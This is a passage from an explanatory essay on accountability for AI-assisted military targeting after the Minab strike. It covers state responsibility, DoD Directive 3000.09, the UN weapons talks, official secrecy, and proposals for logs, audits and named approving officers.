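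That would change if her staff told her that the target files were years out of date and she ordered the attack anyway. A court could then judge her conduct without knowing how the software worked, and she might be liable for her own order as well as for what her subordinates did. The Minab inquiry therefore has to establish who received the reported warnings. Whether the failure went beyond negligence, as the UN mission thinks it did, also matters legally. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the school strike and a second attack, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes. Its report does not bind any court, but it could support a later case, according to Hindustan Times.

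Opacity affects state responsibility less than any other part of the law. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in their official role, even if they exceed their orders, and it owes reparation when they break international law. A claim against a state doesn't require anyone to identify a guilty officer or explain how a network works. The victim's government still has to show that there was a breach, and it needs a forum that can hear the claim. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on why the crew fired. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

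### A rule about weapons

The main American policy in this area is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last updated in 2023. Under the directive, people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when those weapons use force. The wording is deliberately flexible and does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander might exercise her judgment by choosing the area and hours in which a weapon may fire.

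The directive covers how weapons select and attack targets, whereas planning software only suggests targets to people. If an officer enters coordinates that a program suggested and a missile flies to them as designed, the weapon may comply fully with the directive. The missiles at Minab could have met every reliability requirement and still destroyed the school.

A bill in the House of Representatives would close this gap. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would extend the directive to AI systems that support, recommend or materially influence decisions about force, including systems for operational planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a big change. He said conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, while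 it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision.

The Pentagon also wants to revise the directive, partly for other reasons. In May 2026 Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, told a Senate subcommittee that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples were mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A clearer definition would help, but on its own it would still leave out planning software.

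### International talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. The draft elements cover weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, but they too leave out programs that recommend a target to an officer. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a binding text, although Hehir counts 130 governments in favour of one.

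In 2023 the United States launched a broader political declaration on military AI that explicitly includes decision-support systems. States that endorse it say their own defence personnel should be able to audit such systems. But the declaration is not legally binding and does not commit states to sharing the audit results with outsiders.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is useful as a shared position between rivals, but it includes no way to check compliance. It also allows both leaders to take advice from a machine, so a president who launched because a system wrongly reported an attack would still have complied with it.

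### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, explains why outsiders struggle to check this kind of conduct. Security agencies are already a black box because they classify what they do. When they adopt AI, they add a second black box inside the first, a system that even their own staff may not understand.

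Official secrecy and the difficulty of explaining the system's reasoning are separate barriers to accountability, and removing one leaves the other in place. If the Pentagon gave Congress every file on the railway strike, members would learn that a system with a good record had recommended the junction, but not why. Even if engineers could explain the system perfectly, only people with a security clearance would receive the explanation. The workers' families would be no better off in either case.

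In the Minab case, official secrecy seems to matter more than the opacity of the machine. The known causes are old data, missing staff and haste, which people can understand, but the public knows about them mainly because officials talked to reporters. The rules are also partly secret. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new version envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but outsiders cannot compare that reply with the full text.

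Official watchdogs can examine military AI programs that secrecy hides from the public, and in October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published its findings. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of 64 planned measures remained incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). If nobody monitors a system in use, there may be no record of its mistakes to disclose.

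Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on 16 September, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and three research institutes, and included Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. If so, a record showing only that somebody pressed "approve" would be weak evidence that a person controlled the decision.

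### Logs, audits and names

Just Security compares several senators' proposals for stronger records. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require documentation and audits for the most consequential uses of AI. Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records relating to targeting decisions. Adam Schiff's would make a named commander legally accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and would set up a store of reports on incidents and failures. The table adds two measures, saved software and written reasons.

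| Measure | What it could prove | What it could not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped logs | That AI was used, what it displayed, and how long a reviewer had the file open | Whether the reviewer thought about it |
| Saved inputs and software version | Whether the advice changes when investigators change one fact | Why the system gave that advice, in terms people can understand |
| Audits and incident reports | Whether the same failure keeps happening | Who is at fault for one strike |
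| A named approving officer | Who has to answer questions | Whether she had the time and information to judge |
| Written reasons at the time of approval | What she said she was relying on before she knew the result | Whether she really relied on it |

Logs would have settled the question about Iraq, and they cost little to keep. As a civilian precedent, the National Archives advises agencies to keep AI results as records when they rely on them in making decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. But the review times in a log can mislead, because a reviewer may have been on the phone for nine of the ten minutes logged for a file, or may have approved a strike in twenty seconds after studying the site the week before.

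Saving the system's inputs is the most useful measure against opacity itself. Investigators of the railway strike could then rerun the system and find out what it responded to, even if they never learned the strike's purpose.

Audits depend on what people report. Just Security notes that most of the bills focus on technical failures and that few require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on a machine. The Minab strike might not count as an incident under such rules, because the missiles flew where officers sent them and Palantir says its software worked.

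Naming an officer makes it harder for everyone to blame someone else, but it is also the easiest measure to satisfy on paper. Schiff's wording would let one commander answer for a whole class of engagements, perhaps 1,000 targets in a day. She could truthfully say she had never heard of the school. If the people who set the pace and cut the checking staff don't have to sign anything, the named officer could become the kind of scapegoat Filler mentions. The law could also require their names on the orders that set the number of targets and reviewers.

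The Senate's version of the annual defence bill draws on several of these proposals. It would give commanders "ultimate human responsibility", meaning that they can supervise and stop a system's use of force, make sure it obeys the law, and understand the weapon's operational context. The commander in the railway example might meet most of this definition, because it does not require her to know why the system recommended the strike. Congress had not agreed on a final bill by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

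If Central Command keeps the only copy of the Minab logs, it controls the evidence about its own mistake. A copy sent automatically to an inspector general when each strike is approved would be harder to lose or alter, and investigators could open it without the command's permission. The public might still have to wait years to see it.
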